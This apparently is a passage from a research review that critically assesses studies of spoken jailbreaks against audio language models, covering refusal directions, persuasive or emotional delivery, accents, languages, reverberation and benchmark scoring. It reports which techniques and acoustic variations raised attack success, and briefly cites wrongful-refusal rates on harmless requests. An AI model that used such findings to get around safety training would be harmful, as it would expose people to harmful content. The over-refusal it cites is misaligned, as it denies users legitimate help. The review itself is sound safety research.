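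A classifier finds accidental differences when there are few prompts and many dimensions. Chen and colleagues therefore first compress each vector to 15 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They chose 15 by running the method on samples from two identical distributions, for which the correct answer is 0. The estimate was 0.006 with 15 dimensions and 0.85 without compression.

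This check can reveal an overestimate but not an underestimate, which is the more serious error for the theorem. Discarding dimensions can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the KL divergence after compression is at most the original one. If speech and text differ along a direction in which the data vary little, the compressed vectors won't show it, although the model might still respond to it. The true limit on the difference between speech and text could then be well above 0.10 for PAP, and the close match with the observed drop of 0.09 would be partly luck.

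In a sensitivity test, Chen and colleagues varied the number of dimensions from 13 to 17, and their estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.07. They describe this as stable, and it is compared with a curse line at 2. But because of the square root, small KL values matter more than they seem to. A value of 0.02 allows a difference of 0.10, and 0.07 allows 0.19.

The high estimates may have a different problem, which is that they are as high as the estimator can go. The four values above the curse line for the two models lie close together, between 2.93 and 3.33, although they cover three jailbreaks and two different causes of failure. Values in this range correspond to a classifier that is typically 95 to 97% sure a recording is speech. When two sets of vectors separate completely, the true KL divergence is infinite, but the procedure calibrates the classifier's probabilities and keeps them away from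 0 and 1, so it always returns a finite number. The ceiling is an inference from the method and the numbers, since Chen and colleagues do not discuss one. If the inference is right, a value of about 3 means only that the two sets are easy to tell apart, and the difference between 2.93 and 3.33 is not meaningful.

A ceiling would also affect the evidence that a lower KL divergence goes with better carry-over. Chen and colleagues compare the KL estimate with the share of the text score kept in speech and find correlations of −0.94 to −0.96, both across jailbreaks and across models. But few of the original recordings had KL values between 1 and 2, so much of the correlation comes from the difference between a low group and a high group. Three of the four models compared are from the Qwen family and the fourth is InteractiveOmni, so any property that sets InteractiveOmni apart, including poorer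 speech comprehension, would produce a similar correlation across models.

To get intermediate cases, Chen and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the recordings. The correlation held, at −0.84 overall for the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni and −0.77 for the larger one. But noise also makes words harder to understand. If the model can't make out a jailbreak, the jailbreak will fail and its representation will drift away from that of the written version. The experiment therefore shows that drift and failure occur together, but not whether the drift explains the failure or the model simply misheard the words.

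### What a large divergence rules out

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for carry-over, but a jailbreak can carry over without meeting it. Some trace of the voice may make two distributions easy to tell apart without affecting the reply. The classifier would find that trace and the KL divergence would be high, but the jailbreak would work just as well in speech. ReNeLLM on Qwen3-Omni may be an example. Chen and colleagues report that the KL estimate for ReNeLLM stays above the curse line, yet the jailbreak kept 84% of its score on that model.

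The curse line depends on which inequality the proof uses. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, another standard result, limits the total variation distance to $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, which never reaches 1 for a finite divergence. It allows a difference of up to 0.93 at a KL divergence of 2 and up to 0.98 at 3.33. These limits are too loose to be useful in practice, but they show that nothing sudden happens at 2. The guarantee becomes too weak to matter well before that point.

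### Whether one representation settles the reply

The proof assumes that the reply depends only on $z$. This assumption is the theory's largest departure from how a language model works.

A language model keeps an internal vector for every position in the prompt at every layer, and later computations can use all of them. The final-layer vector at the last position determines the next token, so the proof applies exactly to the first word of the reply. To produce the second word, the model uses the stored vectors for the whole prompt again, so the proof doesn't cover the rest of a harmful answer, which is hundreds of words long. In a middle layer, one vector doesn't determine even the first word, because the layers above it also use the other positions.

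Letting $z$ stand for all the stored vectors together would not repair the proof. A spoken prompt takes up far more positions than a written one, so the distributions for speech and text would not overlap. The KL divergence would then be infinite, and we could conclude nothing from the theorem about any prompt. The argument therefore relies on an assumption that the theorem doesn't prove, that the model mostly ignores the differences that remain once the meaning has been extracted.

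Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, tested an assumption much like this one on ordinary questions rather than jailbreaks. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni and three other models the same questions as speech and as text. At each layer, they measured how similar the speech and text representations were and how strongly the model favoured the right answer over the wrong ones. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the representations were close in the middle layers, but in the last six of its 28 layers the preference for the right answer could still differ between the spoken and written versions of a question.

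These differences affected the answers. On a set of reasoning problems, the model got 72.7% right in text and 59.9% in speech. Most of that gap came from one type of problem, which required following a chain of statements about who is lying. Accuracy on those problems fell from 89.6% to 52.0%, while accuracy on navigation problems was 58.0% in both text and speech. A jailbreak with a nested structure resembles the chain of statements more than it resembles a simple question, which might partly explain why some jailbreaks lose more force than others when spoken. This is speculation, because nobody seems to have run the same analysis on jailbreaks.

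Hsu and colleagues also found that the model spread its attention more widely over spoken prompts. In the late layers, 90% of its attention typically covered 3.7 times as many positions for speech as for text. When they edited the attention but left the input unchanged, the model's separation between candidate answers changed. So that separation depends on how the late layers distribute their attention as well as on the representations they receive.

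In another experiment, they adjusted the speech representations to have the same averages and spreads as the text ones. Accuracy fell from 62.3% to 46.8% with the adjustment at the input layer, and to 61.2% with it at the last layer. It should have risen if statistical closeness made a model treat speech like text. Matching averages and spreads is much cruder than lowering the KL divergence, and it may have destroyed information the model needed, but the result is still a reason not to treat a small KL divergence as the cause of similar behaviour.

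The idea behind *The Alignment Curse* may still be right. There is direct evidence that models rely on the same internal mechanisms to refuse spoken and written requests. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) used 588 plain harmful requests read aloud, each paired with a harmless request on the same subject. In each layer they tested, they subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones, which gave a direction in activation space. They then removed the component along that direction while the model processed a request, and measured how much its first token shifted from refusing towards complying.

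In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction in layer 16 lowered the model's lean towards refusal, measured in log-odds, from 6.85 to about −0.25. The equivalent removal at the projector, where the sound enters the language model, changed it by only 0.013. Refusal of spoken requests thus depends on layers that came from the text model. Foo and Lee also computed the direction from written prompts alone. Removing it while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. In the opposite test, the speech direction had 73% of the effect of the text direction on written prompts.

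Shared wording explains at most part of the effect, because rewording the spoken requests reduced it by only a quarter. The size of the effect also depends on which harmless requests are used for comparison. It shrank from 7.10 to 1.79 when naturally phrased requests replaced templates, though it remained far larger than in an early layer.

The argument in *The Alignment Curse* depends on something like a shared tendency to refuse written and spoken requests. If a written jailbreak works by weakening that tendency, it should also work in speech, whether or not the rest of the representation matches. Consistent with this, *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that refusal directions computed separately for different kinds of input were highly similar in three multimodal models, most of all in the final layer. But a shared direction doesn't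 guarantee equal refusal rates, because the spoken and written versions of a prompt can lie at different points along it.

Even with a shared direction, a shift in the first token may not change the whole reply. The intervention by Foo and Lee turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5, although the first token shifted by a similar amount in all four. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 had a stronger tendency to refuse to begin with, which may account for some of the difference. On models like these, even a perfect guarantee about the first token would be of little use for predicting how much harmful content a spoken jailbreak obtains.

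## The case that speech makes models less safe than text

Some researchers argue that speech itself makes a model easier to attack, which goes further than saying that text jailbreaks keep their force when read aloud. This could mean that plain harmful requests succeed more often in speech than in text, or that jailbreaks do. The LLaMA-Omni results have already shown that one can be true without the other.

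### Plain requests, typed and spoken

In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2025), Yang, Qu and colleagues tested four open models and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 350 harmful questions, given both as text and as synthetic speech. On average, the open models gave a harmful reply to 69.14% of the spoken questions at least once in five tries. The average per try was 51.4%.

The team ran one text test with only the typed question and another that added an instruction to give detailed steps. The spoken questions always came with a similar typed instruction, so the second text test is the fair comparison, and the modality gaps below use it. All figures measure success within five tries.

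| Model | Text, question only | Text with instruction | Speech with instruction | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.7% | 44.0% | 77.2% | +33.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.0% | 28.5% | 56.7% | +28.2 |
| SALMONN-7B | 32.8% | 63.9% | 67.3% | +3.4 |
| SALMONN-13B | 45.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% | +5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% | +1.4 |

The gap averages 17.5 points across the four open models. Comparing speech with the bare typed question would raise it to 39.4 points, but about 22 of those points come from the added instruction rather than the sound.

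The gap is large on the two Qwen models and small on the two SALMONN models. SALMONN is built on Vicuna, a text model without safety training, so it had little refusal behaviour that speech could weaken. Vicuna answered more than three quarters of the typed questions when they came with the instruction.

Yang and colleagues also report that the two Qwen models were 45.15 points less safe than the text model their developers started from. About 14 of those points are the difference between the original text model and the audio models on typed questions, so the audio training had apparently weakened refusals in text as well. The other 31 points are the average modality gap.

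Part of that gap may arise because sound of any kind, even without speech, seems to disturb these models' refusals. When the team typed the bare question and attached a few seconds of silence or random noise, Qwen-Audio's success rate changed by up to 32.58 points. Silence had a marked effect only on the Qwen models, while noise affected all four. On the newer open models in *RedVox*, speech generally led to even more harmful replies than silence or noise did.

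Other tests found smaller gaps. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), Feng, Liu and colleagues gave ten models the 520 AdvBench requests as text and as speech. A judge model counted a reply as unsafe if it followed the request and contained harmful information. On average, 19.9% of replies were unsafe when the requests were spoken in a neutral voice, compared with 14.7% in text. The whole increase came from three models that already had weak safety behaviour, the two SALMONN models and Typhoon-Audio. The other seven averaged 4.3% in text and 4.0% in speech.

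Feng, Liu and colleagues conclude that most models are less safe in speech than in text. Six of the ten models gave more unsafe replies in speech, as counted by a judge model and averaged over the six emotions tested. Nine of the ten refused less often in speech, but non-refusals include useless replies. On SALMONN-7B, non-refusals rose from 20% in text to 87% in speech, while unsafe replies rose only from 24% to 28%. Yang and colleagues also noticed that the SALMONN models often answered with irrelevant text instead of refusing.

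The two studies got different results for Qwen2-Audio. Yang and colleagues found a gap of +17 points per try, while Feng, Liu and colleagues found −0.8 points with the neutral voice. They used different requests, and only Yang and colleagues added an instruction to give detailed steps. That instruction could matter more in speech, because the model receives it as text while the harmful part is in the recording, but neither group tested this.

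Aloufi and colleagues found opposite effects in two models under the same test. Phi-4-Multimodal's replies were slightly more toxic when the request was spoken, and Qwen2-Audio's when it was typed. For more recent systems, *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a benchmark with matched text and audio inputs, reports that leading open and commercial models refuse harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but often protect secrets such as account numbers less well in speech.

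Plain requests therefore succeed more often in speech on some models, but not on audio models in general. Averages can make the effect look more widespread than it is. In Peng and colleagues' results, the average success rate over twelve models rises from 17.0% in text to 21.5% in speech, but LLaMA-Omni alone accounts for 4.1 of the 4.5 points.

### Jailbreaks and the way they are spoken

The main evidence that jailbreaks are more effective in speech comes from *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The study tested DeepInception, a jailbreak that uses a story within a story, on GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni. A synthesiser read the same written prompts in five persuasive speaking styles. The main results compare text with whichever style worked best, so both the input type and the delivery change.

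The paper also tests a neutral voice as a control, which makes it possible to separate the two. These are the attack success rates on three sets of requests.

| Model | Requests | Text | Neutral voice | Best of five styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | AdvBench | 44.4% | 48.1% | 57.9% |
| | JailbreakBench | 40.0% | 47.3% | 66.7% |
| | MaliciousInstruct | 43.0% | 49.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | AdvBench | 86.2% | 84.0% | 88.7% |
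| | JailbreakBench | 84.0% | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| | MaliciousInstruct | 73.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AdvBench | 98.9% | 56.2% | 84.6% |
| | JailbreakBench | 76.7% | 62.3% | 70.3% |
| | MaliciousInstruct | 93.0% | 66.0% | 86.0% |

On GPT-4o Realtime, the neutral voice added 4 to 7 points to the text result, and the best style added another 6 to 19. On AdvBench, the neutral voice accounted for only 3.7 of the 13.5 points gained. The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash are less consistent. The neutral voice scored slightly lower than text on AdvBench but 17 points higher on MaliciousInstruct, which has only 100 requests. The paper reports the best-style result on that set as 86% in its main comparison but 92% elsewhere, and doesn't explain the difference.

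Picking the best of five styles can make a chance difference look like a real effect. On MaliciousInstruct, four of the five styles did no better than the neutral voice on GPT-4o Realtime, so the reported gain comes entirely from the fifth. The AdvBench results are more convincing because all five styles beat the neutral voice, by 5.6 to 9.8 points.

The neutral figures are somewhat uncertain. Yu and colleagues report a second comparison on AdvBench in which the neutral voice reached 48.6% on GPT-4o Realtime, 88.0% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 80.3% on Qwen2.5-Omni. The GPT-4o Realtime result barely affects the comparison with text, but the Gemini result turns a small loss in neutral speech into a small gain. The Qwen2.5-Omni result is 24 points above the figure in the table, which is too large a difference to be random variation on 520 requests. Speech weakened the jailbreak on Qwen2.5-Omni in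 both comparisons, by 43 points in the table and 19 points in the second comparison.

Two smaller checks used other recordings. For one, people read 20 of the prompts aloud; for the other, a different synthesiser read 50.

| Recording | Model | Text | Plain speech | Styled speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 20 prompts | GPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Second synthesiser, 50 prompts | GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 54% |
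| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 76% | 78% |

In all four comparisons, speech succeeded more often than text only when the delivery was styled. The samples are tiny (a 10-point gain in the human recordings is two prompts), but the results fit the main ones on GPT-4o. For this jailbreak, delivery seems to matter more than the change from text to speech. Yu and colleagues also attribute the gain to delivery, though elsewhere they describe speech in general as the weakness.

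The lower success rate of spoken jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-Omni is not a sign of better safety. Only 13.1% of the failed spoken attempts analysed were refusals. In the rest, the model apparently accepted the request but stopped too early, repeated itself endlessly or did both, so its answer was unusable. Chen and colleagues found that a shorter, persuasion-based jailbreak lost little effectiveness in speech on the same model, so the problem may depend on the prompt.

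The paper's most striking result, a 98.26% success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash, comes from AdvWave, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt after seeing how the target responds. The version that Yu and colleagues compared it with succeeded 89.61% of the time and was also spoken, so the comparison does not measure a gap between speech and text.

Delivery had very little effect on plain requests. On 300 of them, an urgent voice raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime (about two more answers) and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash (about four more). A persuasive voice may strengthen a jailbreak that already works some of the time, but these results give little reason to think it can replace one.

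### Emotion

People's voices vary even when they aren't acting. Feng, Liu and colleagues tested whether a speaker's mood affects safety when the words stay the same. They synthesised each AdvBench request in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities each, keeping the speaker's characteristics fixed. This gave 16 recordings per request, or 8,320 in total. The team remade any emotional recording unless at least three listeners agreed on its emotion and intensity.

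The table shows the unsafe rate for the typed requests and for the emotions with the fewest and the most unsafe replies.

| Model | Text | Lowest in speech | Highest in speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.3% | 1.2% (angry) | 2.8% (sad) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0% | 0.1% (angry) | 0.4% (sad) |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.9% | 0.4% (neutral, angry) | 1.0% (fearful) |
| SALMONN-7B | 23.7% | 21.7% (fearful) | 34.2% (neutral) |
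| SALMONN-13B | 48.5% | 70.8% (angry) | 81.0% (disgusted) |
| Typhoon-Audio | 45.2% | 64.0% (neutral) | 71.8% (angry) |
| SpeechGPT | 19.0% | 12.8% (angry) | 17.5% (neutral) |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2% | 3.1% (sad) | 8.0% (angry) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.1% | 1.7% (neutral) | 3.1% (disgusted, happy) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.4% | 2.8% (angry) | 4.8% (disgusted) |

The gap in unsafe replies between the most and least dangerous emotions ranged from a quarter of a percentage point on Qwen2.5-Omni to 12.5 points on SALMONN-7B. No emotion was the most dangerous on every model. Anger produced the most unsafe replies on MiniCPM-o and Typhoon-Audio but the fewest on SALMONN-13B and SpeechGPT, and the neutral voice produced the most on two models. Averaged over all ten models, the emotions differed little, from 18.9% unsafe replies for fearful speech to 20.8% for disgusted speech.

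Averaging over intensities can also hide an effect. On MiniCPM-o, mild and medium anger gave unsafe rates of about 3.5%, close to the rate for the neutral voice, but strong anger gave 16.9%. Developers who tested only mild anger would have missed this increase.

Feng, Liu and colleagues also conclude that medium intensity is often the most dangerous, but their evidence is thin. They compared intensities using the worst emotion for each model, and medium produced the most unsafe replies on five of the ten models. On one of those five, DeSTA2.5-Audio, the low, medium and high versions produced 6, 7 and 3 unsafe replies, each out of 520.

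A speaker's emotion may affect a model's internal refusal signal without changing many replies. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) measured how far spoken requests activated a refusal direction in Qwen2-Audio, similar to the directions that Foo and Lee studied. A neutral voice scored +0.42, a panicked voice −0.31 and a fast one −0.18. The paper treats the result as exploratory, and its recording of a commanding voice came from a different speaker. In the experiment by Feng, Liu and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio's unsafe rate stayed below 3% for every emotion, so a weaker refusal signal may not lead to a harmful answer.

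Speech can be less safe than text even if a model refuses spoken and typed harmful requests equally often, because the model may fail to act on risks conveyed only by sound. For example, a question that is harmless from an adult may call for a different answer if the speaker is clearly a child. According to *VoxSafeBench*, models often answer as usual when the risk comes from the speaker or the surroundings. The most capable models could usually identify the relevant sound when asked about it, and they responded properly when the same information was in words, but they failed to act on it when they could only hear it.

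### Real people, synthetic voices and accents

Almost all of these experiments used synthetic speech, so their results might depend on quirks of the synthesisers. Peng and colleagues checked this with 246 plain harmful requests. Six doctoral students, a man and a woman from each of three groups (Chinese, Indian and White American), recorded every request. The team also varied the synthesiser, the gender of the synthetic voice and its English accent. The table gives average success rates over twelve models.

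| Voice | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Default synthetic voice, US accent | 22.1% |
| Human recordings | 21.5% |
| Three other synthesisers | 21.9% to 22.8% |
| Male / female synthetic voice | 23.5% / 23.4% |
| British accent | 22.1% |
| Australian accent | 23.8% |
| Indian accent | 24.5% |

Human and synthetic speech gave nearly the same result. The paper lists GLM-4-Voice's default rate as 26.4% in one place and 19.5% in another, and using the lower value would eliminate the 0.6-point difference by bringing the default average down to the human average of 21.5%. The largest change on any single model was on SALMONN, from 38.6% with the default voice to 33.5% with human speakers. The human figures combine all six speakers, so they can't show whether one person's voice worked much better than another's.

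Peng and colleagues conclude that gender, accent and synthesiser have little effect. This holds on average, but the British accent had large effects on some models. It lowered the jailbreak success rate on SALMONN from 38.6% to 19.1%, and raised it on Spirit LM from 27.2% to 39.8% and on SpeechGPT from 20.7% to 26.8%. Across the twelve models, the increases and decreases cancel almost exactly, so the average stays at 22.1%, although the typical model's rate moved by 3.9 points in one direction or the other.

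A large relative change can also be easy to miss when success rates are low. On Qwen2-Audio, the male and female voices each succeeded 15.4% of the time, about twice as often as the default voice at 7.3%, but this adds only 0.7 points to the average over twelve models. The average is useful for judging whether accents generally make speech less safe, but a developer needs the figures for their own model.

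*AOR-Bench* (2026) found similar differences between newer models when it tested harmless requests that sound harmful. Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 49.8% of them in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one. Faster speech led to more wrongful refusals on Gemini 2.5 and fewer on MiMo-V2-Omni. Emotion changed the rates by only a few points. A happy voice raised Gemini 2.5's rate from 65.8% to 68.5% and lowered Qwen3-Omni's from 49.8% to 44.5%.

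Accents had a much larger effect in one part of *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025), by Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. They tested five open models that refuse most plain requests. Attacks read by synthetic voices trained on regional English, such as Kenyan or Australian English, succeeded 2.5% of the time on average. When the voices were trained on another language and made to read English, the average success rate was 11.4%, ranging from 2.8% for a Chinese voice to 19.3% for a Japanese one.

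Roh and colleagues call the first group "natural" accents and the second "synthetic", but a synthesiser produced both. A voice designed for Japanese may pronounce English words differently from a Japanese person speaking English. The high rates could therefore come from odd or unclear pronunciation, and they don't show that real people with these accents would get more harmful answers. For regional English, Peng and colleagues also found only small average effects.

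The largest increase in jailbreak success that Roh and colleagues report, 57.25 percentage points, came from adding reverberation to a Kenyan-accented voice. Jailbreaks in that voice succeeded against the model MERaLiON 4.0% of the time without reverberation and 61.25% of the time with it. This is evidence that distorted sound can make a model less safe, but it provides little evidence about the effect of accents.

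### Languages

Roh and colleagues also translated the AdvBench requests into five languages and gave them to the models in both typed and spoken form. Their results are among the few that let readers calculate a modality gap for each language.

| Language | Text | Speech | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4% | 2.0% | −0.4 |
| Portuguese | 6.1% | 6.3% | +0.2 |
| French | 3.5% | 4.8% | +1.3 |
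| Spanish | 3.2% | 5.4% | +2.3 |
| Italian | 4.1% | 6.5% | +2.5 |
| German | 3.9% | 12.3% | +8.4 |

Averaged over all six languages, spoken attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time and text attacks 3.9%, which makes speech 1.6 times as successful. The figure of 3.1 times in the paper's abstract is true only of German. In English, speech was slightly safer on average, but only because the success rate on one model, MiniCPM-o, fell from 5.0% in text to 1.3% in speech. On the other four models, the average rose from 1.7% to 2.2%.

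Differences this small may also reflect errors by the judge model. In a manual check, it wrongly flagged 1.6% of replies as unsafe, and 4% of the German ones, so most of the apparent successes in German text could be mistakes. Such mistakes could explain the 8.4-point gap only if they were much more common for replies to speech.

The models answered 90% of ordinary spoken questions correctly in English but only 63% in German, so good comprehension doesn't explain why they did better in German. Roh and colleagues suggest that the models had received too little safety training on audio, and that transcription errors or features of a language's sounds might help a request get past text-based safeguards. They didn't test these explanations separately.

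Peng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their tests, the average success rate was 22.1% in spoken English, 12.2% in German and 6.5% in Russian, and all nine other languages were below English. They suspect the models had seen too little training data in those languages. If so, the lower rates partly reflect models that could not follow the request. For instance, VITA-1.0 dropped from 41.5% in English to 3.3% in German. Such models lower the average, whereas Roh and colleagues chose models that refused nearly everything in English, so the success rates could hardly fall further in other languages.

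Two models, Qwen2-Audio and DiVA, appear in both studies, and on these the results agree for German and French.

| Model | Study | English speech | French speech | German speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Peng and colleagues | 7.3% | 12.2% | 20.3% |
| | Roh and colleagues | 1.9% | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| DiVA | Peng and colleagues | 7.7% | 13.8% | 17.1% |
| | Roh and colleagues | 1.0% | 3.1% | 10.0% |

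Both teams found that spoken German got past these models' refusals more often than spoken English, even though their overall averages point in opposite directions. Spanish did slightly worse than English in Peng and colleagues' tests but better in Roh and colleagues' tests. Only Roh and colleagues also tested the translations as text. On both models, German succeeded less often in text than in speech (4.6% on Qwen2-Audio and 0.6% on DiVA), so translation alone does not explain the increase.

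## Why studies disagree: the jailbreak chosen, the number of tries and the scoring

Peng and colleagues have published two editions of JALMBench with opposite results. In the earlier one, the four text jailbreaks succeeded an average of 49.7% of the time in text and 37.5% in speech, so reading them aloud seemed to weaken them. In the edition for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, the averages were 43.0% in text and 44.3% in speech. Both editions tested the same four attacks on the same twelve models, but the team changed the set of requests and the way it counted successes. Differences like these also explain much of the disagreement between papers.

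### Two editions of one benchmark

The earlier edition used 50 harmful requests and the later one 246. The number of recordings grew from about 51,000 to more than 245,000, which is over 1,000 hours of audio. The table gives success rates averaged over the twelve models. DI stands for DeepInception.

| Prompt | Earlier edition, text → speech | Modality gap | ICLR edition, text → speech | Modality gap |
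|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 14.2% → 16.3% | +2.1 | 17.0% → 21.5% | +4.5 |
| ICA | 16.0% → 10.8% | −5.2 | 15.6% → 42.3% | +26.7 |
| DI | 42.2% → 21.0% | −21.2 | 36.8% → 21.8% | −15.0 |
| DAN | 45.3% → 25.0% | −20.3 | 33.2% → 22.8% | −10.4 |
| PAP | 95.2% → 93.3% | −1.9 | 86.3% → 90.4% | +4.1 |

The later average is above zero because of ICA, which puts worked examples of harmful answers before the request. In the earlier edition, every ICA prompt had three examples. For the later one, the team also recorded versions with one and two examples, and counted a request as answered if any of the three versions worked. This combined success rate was 42.3% in speech, compared with 30.9% for one example alone, 18.9% for two and 10.6% for three. The three-example rate was almost the same as the earlier edition's 10.8%, so the models had not become easier to attack with the original prompt.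 If the three-example rate replaces the combined rate, the four jailbreaks average 36.4% in speech, and speech is again weaker than text, by 6.6 points.

Peng and colleagues adopted the new rule because the models accept recordings of different lengths, and three versions give each model a better chance of receiving one it can process. That is sensible for comparing models with each other, but comparing speech with text also requires three tries in text. The team seems to have written out all three versions, since the later edition has 46 texts per request and the earlier one had 44. But the ICA result in text hardly changed, which suggests that it still counts only one version. The paper has no breakdown of the text results that would show whether it does.

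Extra examples ought to strengthen this attack, but in speech they mostly weakened it. On LLaMA-Omni, success fell from 92.3% with one example to 0.0% with two and 2.8% with three. Comparing these results with the same three versions in text could show whether length is what defeats long spoken jailbreaks, but the text results are missing.

The new requests matter too, although it's hard to say exactly how. Between the editions, DAN's success rate fell by 12 points in text but only 2 in speech, and PAP's fell by 9 in text and 3 in speech. Across all models and attacks, a request for a fake news article that could cause panic succeeded 67% of the time, while one for a hateful political speech succeeded 18% of the time. A different mix of topics can therefore shift an average by more than most gaps between text and speech, but that alone doesn't explain why the text results shifted more than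 the speech results.

The ICLR edition also contains some contradictory figures. It gives two rates for GLM-4-Voice's plain spoken requests, 19.5% and 26.4%. The text rate is 18.7%, so the modality gap is either +0.8 or +7.7 points. Peng and colleagues use the smaller gap when they argue that audio tokens preserve text safety well.

A summary table on defences also has several attack names in the wrong columns. It lists DAN at 42.3% in speech and ICA at 22.8%, the reverse of the detailed results. The breakdown by number of examples confirms that 42.3% belongs to ICA. Using the summary table's figure for DAN would give a gap of +9.1 points instead of −10.4.

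### A few models can decide the average

DAN lost 10.4 points in speech on average across twelve models, but the drop came from two older ones. SpeechGPT fell from 69.9% to 1.2% and SALMONN from 83.3% to 8.5%. Without them, the average would rise slightly, from 24.5% in text to 26.4% in speech. That result is no more stable, because it depends heavily on one commercial model that rose 60 points.

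PAP was more consistent, succeeding more often in speech than in text on eleven of the twelve models. DI did worse in speech on eight, sometimes by more than 50 points. A study of these models would conclude that jailbreaks carry over well to speech if it tested only PAP, but that they mostly don't if it tested only DI.

The choice of jailbreak matters just as much in the 2026 taxonomy paper by Feng and colleagues, which sorts audio attacks by whether they change the words, the voice, the sound signal or the model's internal representations. The paper's audio-only experiment on ten open models compared three ways of rewording the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, all read aloud by one synthesiser.

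| Spoken prompt | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.1% |
| Openly telling the model to ignore its rules | 17.6% |
| Role-play | 37.6% |
| Hiding the request among harmless tasks | 16.5% |

These results show that two jailbreaks can differ by 20 points when the requests, models and voice are the same. They can't be used to measure the gap between text and audio because there was no text condition.

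Here too, a few models account for most of the average. Telling the models to ignore their rules raised the success rate of plain requests by an average of 10.5 points, and 9.5 of those points came from the two Voxtral models. On the larger Voxtral, success rose from 19% to 74%. Across the other eight models it rose from 5.8% to 7.0%, though on one of them, Audio Flamingo 3, it fell from 22% to 7%. In the test by Shen and colleagues, a spoken jailbreak did worse than a plain request, but that was the exception on these models.

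### When any of forty tries counts

PAP has another advantage in JALMBench. JALMBench tried 40 PAP versions of every request, each with a different persuasion technique, and counted the request as answered if any version worked. It gave DAN and DI only one try each per request.

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

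$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The following invented cases show what this does to a jailbreak that loses exactly half its force per try in speech.

| One try, text → speech | Gap | Any of 40 tries, text → speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 20% | −20 | 100% → 100% | 0 |
| 12% → 6% | −6 | 99% → 92% | −8 |
| 2% → 1% | −1 | 55% → 33% | −22 |

In the top row, a large gap disappears. In the middle row, the gap in points stays about the same, but a jailbreak that has lost half its force per try looks almost as strong as before. When success rates per try are very low, the rule widens the gap instead. With 40 tries, it switches from widening the gap to narrowing it at a success rate of about 9% per try.

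PAP's place on this scale can be estimated from the totals. If all the prompts were equally likely to work, each would need a success rate of 4.8% in text to reach the total of 86.3%, and 5.7% in speech to reach 90.4%, a difference of less than one percentage point. At 5.7%, a successful attack would take about 13 prompts on average, close to the 12.7 that Peng and colleagues report. The true average success rate per prompt is probably somewhat higher, because easy requests succeed early and their remaining prompts then add nothing to the total.

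Even so, a single spoken PAP prompt probably works less often in these tests than the single DAN prompt, which succeeded 22.8% of the time. PAP's large lead in JALMBench may come mostly from its forty tries. Its near-equal results in text and speech are therefore weak evidence that an individual prompt works as well in speech as in text.

The formula fits PAP reasonably well because the 40 prompts are different, but it fits badly when researchers repeat one prompt. Yang and colleagues measured a 51.4% success rate per try for plain spoken questions. At that rate, five independent tries would have produced at least one success 97% of the time, but the actual figure was 69.14%. The models apparently answered some questions almost every time and refused others almost every time, so repetition added much less than the formula predicts. Two studies that both report success within several tries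 can therefore differ in how much the extra tries helped.

Feng and colleagues also tested each plain request in 20 spoken versions, with different languages, accents, emotions and speakers. At least one version succeeded for 45.8% of the requests, compared with 7.1% for the default voice alone. The increase must come from the changes to the recording, because the models always chose the most likely next token and would have given the same reply to the same recording. Feng and colleagues call this an acoustic attack, but 86% of the recordings were in a language other than English, and translation changes the words as well as the sound. When the team instead distorted the English recording in 20 ways, the success rate was 22.3%, so the number of tries can't fully explain the 45.8%.

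### Replies that neither refuse nor help

In *The Alignment Curse*, PAP had a non-refusal rate of 0.98 in text and 0.94 in speech, while its StrongREJECT score fell from 0.82 to 0.70. If replies with a refusal phrase score zero, the average score is the non-refusal rate times the average score of the remaining replies:

$$0.82 \approx 0.98 \times 0.84, \qquad 0.70 \approx 0.94 \times 0.74.$$

If the remaining replies had stayed as good as they were in text, the extra refusals would have lowered the score only to about 0.79, so nearly three quarters of the drop comes from worse answers. PAP therefore kept almost all of its force when measured by refusals, but lost about 15% when measured by the quality of the answers. Refusals are more informative about whether safety training protects against spoken jailbreaks, since safety training doesn't aim to make models answer long recordings poorly.

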